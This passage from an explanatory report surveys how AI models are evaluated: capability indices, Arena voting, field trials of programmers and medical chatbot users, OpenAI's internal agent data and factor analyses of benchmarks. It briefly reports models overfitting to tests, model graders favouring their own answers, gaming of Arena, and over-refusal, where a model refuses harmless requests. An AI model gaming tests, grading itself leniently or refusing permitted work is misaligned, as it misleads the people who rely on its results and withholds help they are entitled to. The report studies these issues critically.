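This is good evidence that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from uneven preparation, but it is of limited help to someone buying a model. The models were small even at the time of testing, with no more than 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The method also ranks models by what they could do after extra training, and many companies use models without training them further. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing is still useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy. Leaderboards usually test models directly, and the agreement between benchmarks under direct testing was 0.52.

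The choice of practice material also affects scores. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that one small mathematics model's accuracy on the same benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on which of four sources supplied its 1,000 training examples. The paper's own method avoids practice sets. The model sees one worked example and then practises on the benchmark's questions without the answers, earning a reward whenever its answer matches the most common one among its attempts. This method also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together.

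Wang and Heckel then applied the method to a model and several versions of it that other researchers had further trained in mathematical reasoning. In the published results, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After Wang and Heckel's training, the gap almost disappeared, which suggests that most of the versions had become familiar with the test without reasoning much better. One version, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers, kept its advantage.

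Hardt separately criticizes rankings that combine several benchmarks, because adding weak models can change the order of the strong ones. Suppose an index orders models by their average place on three benchmarks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. If two weak models are added that come last on the first two benchmarks but finish between B and A on the third, B's average stays at 1.67 while A's worsens to 2, so B takes the lead even though neither A nor B has changed.

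Hardt also warns that models acting as graders are biased in their own favour. He thinks benchmarks worked because of rankings, but he does not think today's rankings are sound. In Quanta Magazine's summary of his view, benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

### How a general index works

A general index gives each model one number based on its scores on many benchmarks. A plain average would be unfair, because developers and evaluators run different models on different benchmarks, and 60% on a hard one may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by estimating the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. Their formula resembles one that educational testers use for exam questions:

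score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The formula gives an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Much weaker models score close to 0% and much stronger ones close to 100%. The slope, *α*, controls how sharply the score rises in between.

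Ability has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale they estimate the ability of the original GPT-4 at 1.60 and that of GPT-5, on its high setting, at 2.65. The formula then predicts these WinoGrande scores:

- GPT-4: 1 / (1 + exp(−1.60)) = 83%
- GPT-5: 1 / (1 + exp(−2.65)) = 93%

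A harder benchmark might have a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3. For GPT-4, 3 × (1.60 − 2.5) is −2.7, which gives a score of 6%. For GPT-5, 3 × (2.65 − 2.5) is 0.45, which gives 61%. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 10 points on the easy benchmark and 55 on the hard one.

Only the scores are known, so a computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes by adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks those two were tested on.

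Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, but on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of the models that academic papers evaluate, the index takes a model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as how long it thinks. A company that runs a model on a cheaper setting may get worse results than the model's place in the index suggests.

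One argument for combining benchmarks is that a combined score usually predicts other results better than a single benchmark does. Ho and colleagues compared their combined score, an estimate of a model's ability, with the length of the software tasks the model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The combined score accounted for 85% of the variation in task length (on a logarithmic scale), while the median for single benchmarks was 62%. But task length is also measured on a set of test tasks, so the result does not show that the combined score predicts performance in actual use.

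Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Another analysis of much the same data found a second dimension with a similar pattern. A model's overall score also depends on which benchmarks are included. The set leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight.

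Small differences in rank may matter little. In late 2025 the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap between first and tenth place was less than five months of progress. A buyer might reasonably choose among them on speed or price, which the index doesn't measure.

### Ranking by users' votes

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, has no fixed tasks. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the user votes for the better answer before learning which model wrote each one. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Can we fix AI’s evaluation crisis?* describes Arena as an increasingly popular alternative to benchmarks.

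The votes become ratings through the Bradley-Terry formula, which *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) states in this form:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(*θ*<sub>B</sub> − *θ*<sub>A</sub>))

Each *θ* is a model's rating, and a computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. If A's rating is 0.4 higher than B's, users should prefer A about 60% of the time. If B's is also 0.4 higher than C's, users should prefer A to C about 69% of the time, even if no user has compared the two. This is the same logistic curve as in the general index, with the rival model's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty.

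These ratings, like those on GDPval-AA, show only how models compare with each other. A single ranking also combines votes from users who want different things. To account for this, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* computes 389 separate rankings and estimates, for each vote, how likely each ranking is to reflect the voter's preferences.

The best argument for Arena is that it is a realistic benchmark as well as a leaderboard. Its users bring their own questions, whereas OpenAI had to hire professionals to write tasks for GDPval. New prompts come in all the time, so a developer cannot simply have a model memorise the answers.

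However, a realistic benchmark needs a realistic standard of success as well as realistic prompts. In GDPval, experts took more than an hour on average to make each comparison. An Arena user can vote within seconds, and may prefer a price quotation for its neater layout without checking the prices. A vote is good evidence of which answer someone liked, and for casual conversation that may be most of what matters. It is much weaker evidence that work is correct and complete. There is also no reason to expect the questions people type into Arena to have the same mix of difficulty and subject as the work in a particular company.

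Some people in the industry distrust Arena's results for other reasons. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Nick Heiner points out that the models the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy preferred did not match Arena's ranking, and that people in the industry openly discuss gaming it. Companies have also privately tested unreleased models on Arena. One researcher's preferences are weak evidence against a very large number of votes, but Karpathy may well have been judging models on harder work than most voters.

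### Compass and certificate

In *Compass and certificate*, Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo argues that critics and defenders of benchmarks are usually talking about different uses. Developers use a benchmark as a compass to check whether a change has improved their model. People use it as a certificate when they take the score as proof that a system is good enough to release, buy or allow. A compass only has to rank models correctly, but a certificate also needs a score that is meaningful in absolute terms.

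Koyejo compares this to an older distinction in the evaluation of public programmes. Formative evaluation takes place during development and helps people improve what they are making, as when a teacher comments on a draft. Summative evaluation takes place at the end and decides whether the result is acceptable, as a final exam does. A developer misled by a formative evaluation may waste a training run, but if a summative evaluation passes a system that isn't ready, the people harmed may have had no part in the testing.

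Koyejo concedes to the defenders that benchmarks can guide progress, and cites the ImageNet replication as the cleanest evidence. He also concedes to the critics that a score on MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions, is almost no evidence of whether a model is fit for a real setting. He thinks the defenders have to justify their claim. The replication proves that models can keep their ranking on a new test, but not that they always will, and saturation or training on the test task can point a whole field in the wrong direction.

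A general ranking may be good enough to guide a buyer's choice if the gaps between models are large and the job is not unusual, but it does not guarantee that a model can do the job. Realistic benchmarks come closer to a guarantee because their scores are at least based on work that someone might pay for.

Koyejo believes that we mostly do not yet know how to build a certificate for open-ended systems in real use. This is hardest for regulators, who often need evidence before a system is in use and must expect developers to optimise for whatever test the rules name. It is easier for a company, which can try the model on its own work before committing to it.

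## The case for measuring the work itself

When a company tries a model on its own work, it also tests how its staff use the model. Staff may ask for the wrong thing, miss a mistake, or spend longer checking an answer than they would have spent doing the job. People who hold the third view think these problems largely determine whether AI is worth using, and that even the most realistic benchmarks leave them out. They therefore want to measure outcomes where people actually use AI.

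Whether an agent saves time can depend on how long people take to check its work. Suppose a programmer takes 40 minutes to fix a typical bug, and an agent fixes 80% of such bugs correctly. The programmer checks every fix and redoes the bad ones by hand, which adds an average of 8 minutes per bug (20% of 40). If checking takes 10 minutes, the average bug takes 18 minutes, less than half as long as before. If checking takes 35 minutes, the average bug takes 43 minutes, 3 more than without the agent. The agent would score 80% on a benchmark of these bugs in either case.

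In *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation*, Waters calls accuracy and speed first-order questions. Waters argues that traditional benchmarks cannot capture second-order effects, which are changes in how people and organisations behave once they have an AI system. Field testing, in which evaluators watch people use a system for a long time under normal conditions, can reveal unplanned uses and how people adapt.

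### A trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a field trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The trial tested tools from February to June 2025, so its result is out of date, but we can still learn from its method and from the mistakes people made in predicting the result.

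Becker and colleagues were dissatisfied with earlier research on AI and programmers' productivity. In two laboratory experiments, programmers worked 21% and 56% faster with AI, but one of these experiments had them write a very basic web server. That is unlike most programming, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. In studies of real workplaces, output rose by 14% to 51%, measured by lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise both counts even if no more work gets done, because it may write wordier code or lead people to split one change into several. Measuring work in the field therefore still requires choosing a proxy, and a bad choice can mislead as much as a bad benchmark.

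The trial solved this problem by defining each task before deciding whether the programmer could use AI. The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, with an average of five years on their project. They listed 246 bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they reported their own working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

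The trial measured the proportional change in time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A value of −0.5 would mean that tasks took half as long with AI. To reduce noise, Becker and colleagues also adjusted for how hard the programmers had expected each task to be. The table applies the forecasts and the result to a task that takes two hours without AI.

| | Change in time | Two-hour task |
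|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |

The measured slowdown is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But the programmers' estimate was far outside that range, even though they made it after doing the work. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to learn from users whether AI helps them.

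The setting probably made it hard for AI to help. The programmers already knew the projects well, and these averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. METR (2025) found in separate tests that agents' code often worked but was not usable without changes. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They warned that the result did not show that AI was useless in other work or that later models would fail to help in the same work. METR (2025) also worried that people would overgeneralise the finding.

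### Why the follow-up ran into trouble

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers its central estimate "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect on these programmers.

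The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because the study would forbid AI on half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

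A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if participants hold back a few tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, or 27.5% overall. If the programmer submits only the seven, the trial will find a saving of 5%. The first trial had some of this bias too. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

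Measuring time was another problem. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Others said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. One programmer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

METR believes AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much more. It has considered several other designs, each with a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people from choosing what to submit, but the work would be less like their own. METR could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would prevent them from holding back individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to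 take part.

### Estimates from records of work

Another option is to study work that people have already done with AI and estimate how long it would have taken without it. Nobody has to work without AI, but the time it would have taken is a guess rather than a measurement from a comparison group.

METR (2026) tried to measure the work itself, using 5,305 records of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, the staff did the tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI as without it, depending on the person.

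Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three models to estimate how many hours each accepted change from 41 core contributors would have taken by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours by hand, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% figure comes from only 101 working days, but the share was similarly low, at about 1%, in the second half of 2025, when there was more data. The three models ranked the changes by size in nearly the same order, but they agreed less about the hours. For a typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

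Both analyses treat their results as upper limits on the time saved. Suppose an agent helps a programmer build a small tool in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. The method counts this as nine hours saved. But the programmer might never have built the tool without AI, and if the tool is only slightly useful, the real gain is much less than nine hours.

METR's second trial probably underestimates how much AI speeds up programming, and these records probably overestimate it. The estimates range from a 4% time saving to a thirteenfold speed-up, which is wide enough to support very different views of how much AI helps programmers. Part of that range reflects real differences between people and tasks, but field data has not yet narrowed it much.

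### Medical advice with a person in the middle

Stronger evidence for the third view comes from an Oxford trial led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmark papers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be relevant. The trial then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each had a chatbot to consult: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants had to choose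 a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice.

Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. In a further test, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each model.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

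People given a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they did worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

A model that saw the whole scenario almost always named a relevant condition, but in conversation with a person the models did so only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, often because the person had not told them enough. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. People then failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the conditions people put in their answers were correct only slightly more often (38.7%).

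The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

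The simulated patients were more realistic than an exam but hardly more informative. They did better than real people and varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. A 10-point difference between two scenarios in the simulation corresponded to a difference of only two or three points among real people. For naming conditions, the simulated results had no relationship to the real ones.

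Unrealistic tasks can't easily explain this, because the scenarios were the same throughout and only the person changed. The problem also affects professionals. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

The trial is weaker evidence against rankings. When the three models worked alone, Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions (99.2%) and Command R+ the worst (90.8%). In conversation with people, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, in 73.2% of cases compared with 67.0% for Llama 3. But each of these last two figures has a margin of error of about six points, so the change of order could be due to chance. Three models are also too few to show whether a general ranking would have picked the most helpful one.

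The participants were also not ill, but were paid £2.25 to imagine that they were. Someone with a real headache may describe it more fully, or may be too frightened to think clearly. The trial had real users, but it was less realistic than a field study because the stakes were invented. Its advantage over a field study is that researchers can run such a trial before a product reaches patients.

### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

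AI companies can also measure work as it happens in their own offices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often agents completed the tasks the company's researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

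Agents' success varied greatly with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded on 79% of tasks in watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users. An OpenAI manager deciding what to delegate would learn more from those two figures than from the overall rate.

Researchers set these tasks because they wanted the results, so, unlike with a benchmark, nobody had to guess what realistic work looks like or write a prompt to imitate it. New tasks also arrive all the time, as they do on Arena.

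The trend is also hard to interpret because the mix of tasks may have changed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so the figures do not isolate changes in what agents can do. Suppose agents always succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the work, the overall success rate is 36%. If it grows to three-fifths, the rate rises to 57% even though the agents have not improved. The bias could also go the other way if researchers give better agents harder problems. The increase is large in both time bands, so better agents probably explain some of it, but these figures alone cannot show how much.

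The grading raises further doubts. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report from September, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and the results exclude cases with uncertain outcomes. If agents fail more often in those cases, excluding them makes the success rate too high. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report also needed at least one human intervention. The November comparison uses an updated method.

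Task completion figures also don't show whether research got faster, because they don't record how long people spent writing instructions and checking results, or what they would have done without an agent. Usage figures are an even less direct measure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, but points out that running time is weak evidence of the quality of the work. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still complained about agents' judgement and "AI slop".

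Some of the more persuasive evidence in the September report comes from habits that nobody set out to test. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal help channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. These declines suggest that people had found agents useful enough to change whom they asked for help, but they don't show how much faster research became.

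Outsiders cannot easily check such figures or compare them across companies. Anthropic's own measurements show that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, so comparing it with Anthropic's 26% does not show whose agents are better. Both companies also benefit when their agents look good, and their researchers have far more expertise and larger budgets than most users. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, which few customers could afford.

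### Replies to the third view

Critics of field studies point out that models change faster than researchers can finish studying them. Researchers collected the Oxford trial's data between August and October 2024, but the study appeared in February 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro. The participant in METR's first trial warned that anyone citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

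The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and may not apply to later ones. In the Oxford trial, people left out symptoms because they did not know which ones mattered. That finding should last longer, because people change more slowly than models do. However, a better model might draw out the symptoms by asking better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users will benefit.

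Field studies are also a poor way to choose between models. METR's first trial let programmers use any tool they liked, so it measured the effect of allowing AI, not the quality of a particular model. The Oxford trial compared three models, but it needed 600 responses for each. Even with that many, a difference of less than roughly 6 points between two models could plausibly be due to chance. Comparing ten models this way would take 6,000 responses, while a benchmark can test all ten without recruiting anyone.

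The results also depend heavily on who takes part. METR's second trial missed the most enthusiastic AI users, and OpenAI's data comes almost entirely from them, so neither is a good guide to an ordinary office. A benchmark at least gives every model the same tasks, and no task drops out because it would be tedious to do by hand.

These replies are good reasons not to rely on field studies alone, but they do not justify using a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. A company that chose a medical chatbot by its exam score would have had no warning that its users would do worse than people with a search engine. Waters recommends combining the methods, starting with controlled tests to establish what a system can do, followed by realistic scenarios and then field testing.

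A field study can also show which cheaper tests are reliable. Bean and colleagues did this by comparing their trial's results with those from MedQA and the simulated patients. The simulated patients did not behave like real people. If they had, developers could have used them to test each new model cheaply, with an occasional human trial to confirm that the simulation still worked.

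## Whether realistic benchmarks add information to a general index

If models that do well on the exams and puzzles in a general index also do well on job-like tasks, a realistic benchmark will rank models in much the same order as the index. A company that already has the index will then learn little from the benchmark about which model to choose. Psychologists call what a new test adds to existing ones its incremental validity.

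The most direct evidence comes from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which analyses the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. It covers twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, where a configuration is one model at one setting, such as how long it thinks before answering. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two tests in which an agent serves a simulated customer (τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking). The other eight include graduate-level science questions, physics problems and a test of following instructions. The main results come from the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve.

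Models that did well on one benchmark generally did well on the others. The average correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.79, and no pair was negatively correlated. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

### One ability or several

Correlations like these could come from a single general ability or from several abilities that tend to go together. Factor analysis is a way to look for the difference. It treats each score as the result of a few hidden quantities, called factors, plus something peculiar to the benchmark. With only one factor, the model is:

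score on benchmark *j* = *λ*<sub>j</sub> × *f* + *u*<sub>j</sub>

Here *f* is general ability, *λ*<sub>j</sub> (the "loading") is how strongly benchmark *j* depends on it, and *u*<sub>j</sub> is everything else, including luck. If all scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.8 should therefore have a correlation of 0.64. If two job-like benchmarks with those loadings had a correlation of 0.85, general ability could not explain the excess, and they would probably share a second factor, perhaps skill at job-like work.

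To test whether the economic benchmarks had a factor of their own, Zhu decided before the analysis to count only factors larger than random numbers would be likely to produce. The first factor accounted for as much variation as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks, well above the threshold of 1.79. The second accounted for only 0.91 benchmarks' worth, below its threshold of 1.57, so by this rule the economic benchmarks did not have a factor of their own. The result was the same after Zhu adjusted the scores for models' release dates.

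Zhu also ran the analysis with three factors, although the rule didn't justify it. The first factor then accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. In the version adjusted for release dates, all four economic benchmarks depended mainly on the same factor. It is hard to interpret that factor as a skill at paid work, because a general-knowledge test that penalises invented answers had a loading of 0.69 on it, higher than τ²-Bench (0.50) or τ³-Banking (0.54), which tests how well models serve a bank's customers.

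The test's failure to find a separate economic ability is only moderate evidence that there isn't one. With 96 configurations, chance alone can produce a second factor that explains as much variance as about one and a half benchmarks, so the test would probably miss a skill that made a small difference to each of the four economic scores.

### Predicting one benchmark from the others

In the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. The simplest prediction used a single index, the average of a configuration's other scores, and explained 77.1% of the variation (R²) in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 80.8%.

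This improvement is small but probably not due to chance. The average squared error fell by 0.037, with a confidence interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The improvement suggests that a model's pattern of strengths matters as well as its average. However, the same method improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks by slightly more (0.048 on average). This is a good reason to publish scores on each benchmark separately, but it does not show that the economic benchmarks deserve special attention.

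The result also depends on the method of prediction. The figures above come from ridge regression, which uses a weighted sum of the factors, and three factors also did better than the single index with a similar linear method. Zhu then tried two methods based on decision trees, which group models by whether their scores are above or below certain thresholds. With these, using three factors increased the error, by 0.23 with one method and 0.18 with the other, on average across the four economic benchmarks. The linear result is more believable, because the tree methods were less accurate even with the single index and 96 configurations is not much data for them. But Zhu's plan hadn't specified which method to use, and a finding that changes direction with the method needs confirmation on other data.

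The unexplained fifth could be information about job-like work that the other benchmarks miss, or it could be chance. For GDPval, three factors accounted for 88% of the variation, leaving only 12% unexplained. Even so, Grok 4.3 with reasoning turned off scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored noticeably lower. A company considering either model would have learned something from its GDPval score.

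These predictions also drew on other job-like tests. When Zhu hid GDPval, the other eleven benchmarks still included Terminal-Bench and the two customer-service tests. Testing whether exams alone are enough would require hiding all four economic benchmarks at once, which Zhu did not do.

### Choosing among models of the same season

Different abilities may be correlated across AI models because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. If so, the correlations would be weaker among models released around the same time. Similarly, vocabulary and running speed are correlated among children aged 5 to 15 because older children do better at both, but the correlation is much weaker among ten-year-olds. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505).

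Zhu adjusted for this by measuring how far each score was above or below the score expected from the release date. The first factor's share then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points was just under the 15 points that Zhu had set as the threshold for a substantial effect. The estimate is very uncertain, and its interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

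Buyers normally choose among models released within a few months of each other, and a general index may explain less of the variation in job-like test scores among those models than across several years of models. Suppose a score on a job-like test is the sum of general ability and an unrelated job skill, and an index measures general ability perfectly. Across several years of models, general ability might have a variance of 9 and job skill a variance of 1, so the index would account for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models released within a few months of each other, general ability might have a variance of only 1. If job skill still had a variance of 1, the index would account for only 50%.

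Based on a rough estimate from Zhu's figures, the index would account for about 58% of the variation in economic scores among models of the same age and size, compared with 77% across all models. Release date and model size alone accounted for 45.9% of the variation, leaving 54.1%, while the index left 22.9%. The 58% is the share of the remaining 54.1% that the index would explain, (54.1 − 22.9) / 54.1. This assumes that date and size add nothing to a prediction that already uses the index, and it combines results from two different methods, so the true figure could be quite different.

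Model size can make benchmarks look alike in the same way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and reasoning problems such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and larger models tended to score higher on it. When Kearns subtracted the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

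None of those tasks imitates a job, so the study cannot show whether job-like benchmarks measure something separate. It does show that factor analysis is sensitive to technical choices. When Kearns rescaled the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship with ability, two factors of similar size (41% and 37%) replaced the dominant one, even without adjusting for model size. Claims that one factor explains an exact share of AI ability therefore deserve caution.

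A general index is probably less useful to a buyer comparing newly released models than its overall correlation suggests, but a realistic benchmark may not make up the difference. Zhu found no separate economic factor even after adjusting for release date, and some of what the index misses may be noise.

### What makes two benchmarks agree

Benchmark designers label their tests by the ability they are meant to measure, such as reasoning or knowledge. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked these labels by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. But the rankings often agreed as closely across the two labels as within one. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability, however,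 which could hide smaller differences between the labels.

Some benchmarks clearly measured something different. Refusal tests check whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal tests check whether it also turns down harmless ones. Models that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second. Researchers created the over-refusal tests because a model could get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything.

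A realistic benchmark seems most likely to add information when it can expose a kind of failure that exams cannot. The revised APEX-Agents exposed such a failure in the two models that rarely searched a project's emails. A realistic benchmark that supplies everything the model needs in the prompt, as an exam does, may add less.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks can agree because of how they are scored. When they divided a group of benchmarks by whether a language model does the grading, benchmarks on the same side tended to rank models alike, while sharing a concept such as reasoning or refusal no longer predicted agreement. Many realistic benchmarks rely on model graders, so two of them might agree because they measure the same working skill, or because their graders give high scores to the same kind of answer. The study included only tasks with a single prompt and response,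 so we don't know whether the pattern is as strong for agents that produce files.

### Tests for particular occupations

A general index might rank models well for most work and still be wrong for a particular occupation. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, looked for such cases with a set of benchmarks called EconEvals. They searched about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for requests that matched work activities in O*NET, the database that OpenAI used for GDPval. This gave them 143 benchmarks with 50 requests each. They ran ten models on each benchmark and had a language model compare the answers with those of a reference model.

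The activities mostly produced similar rankings. On 37 of the 143 benchmarks, one model beat all the others by a statistically significant margin, and on 35 of those it was gpt-oss-120b. If different kinds of work required very different abilities, we would expect more variety among the winners. The result supports general rankings, although a grader biased toward gpt-oss-120b's style could have produced the same pattern.

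Wan and colleagues also made a benchmark for each of 43 occupations in GDPval. Public conversations cover only a small part of the work people do, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini play a worker in each occupation and write prompts that would save time. A second model checked that each prompt was realistic and contained enough information to answer. The models' scores on these benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with their GDPval scores for the same occupation. In most comparisons, the occupational benchmarks predicted GDPval at least as well as a general capability benchmark did. Seven of nine were statistically significant.

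The new benchmarks often predicted GDPval better than established tests did, even though they use ordinary text prompts and don't require an agent to work with files. This is some evidence that a test's subject matters. But ten models is a very small sample. For a single occupation, a correlation of 0.67 among ten models is compatible with a true correlation from near 0 to about 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than one might expect, because the same ten models appear in all of them. Wan and colleagues also compared their benchmarks with others one at a time, whereas a general index combines many and would probably be harder to beat.

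### When ImageNet stopped predicting practical results

An older example comes from image recognition, where a popular benchmark did not measure something that practical tests had in common. The ImageNet replication and ImageNot both showed that rankings can hold on new pictures, but those pictures came from the web, as ImageNet's did. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, instead used pictures that people had collected to solve a practical problem. They further trained 19 model designs, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each of six practical tasks. The table gives the results for the models with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet.

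| Practical task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per 10 extra points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying animals photographed by automatic cameras | 0.17 | 1.1 points |
| Grading eye damage caused by diabetes | 0.06 | 0.1 points |
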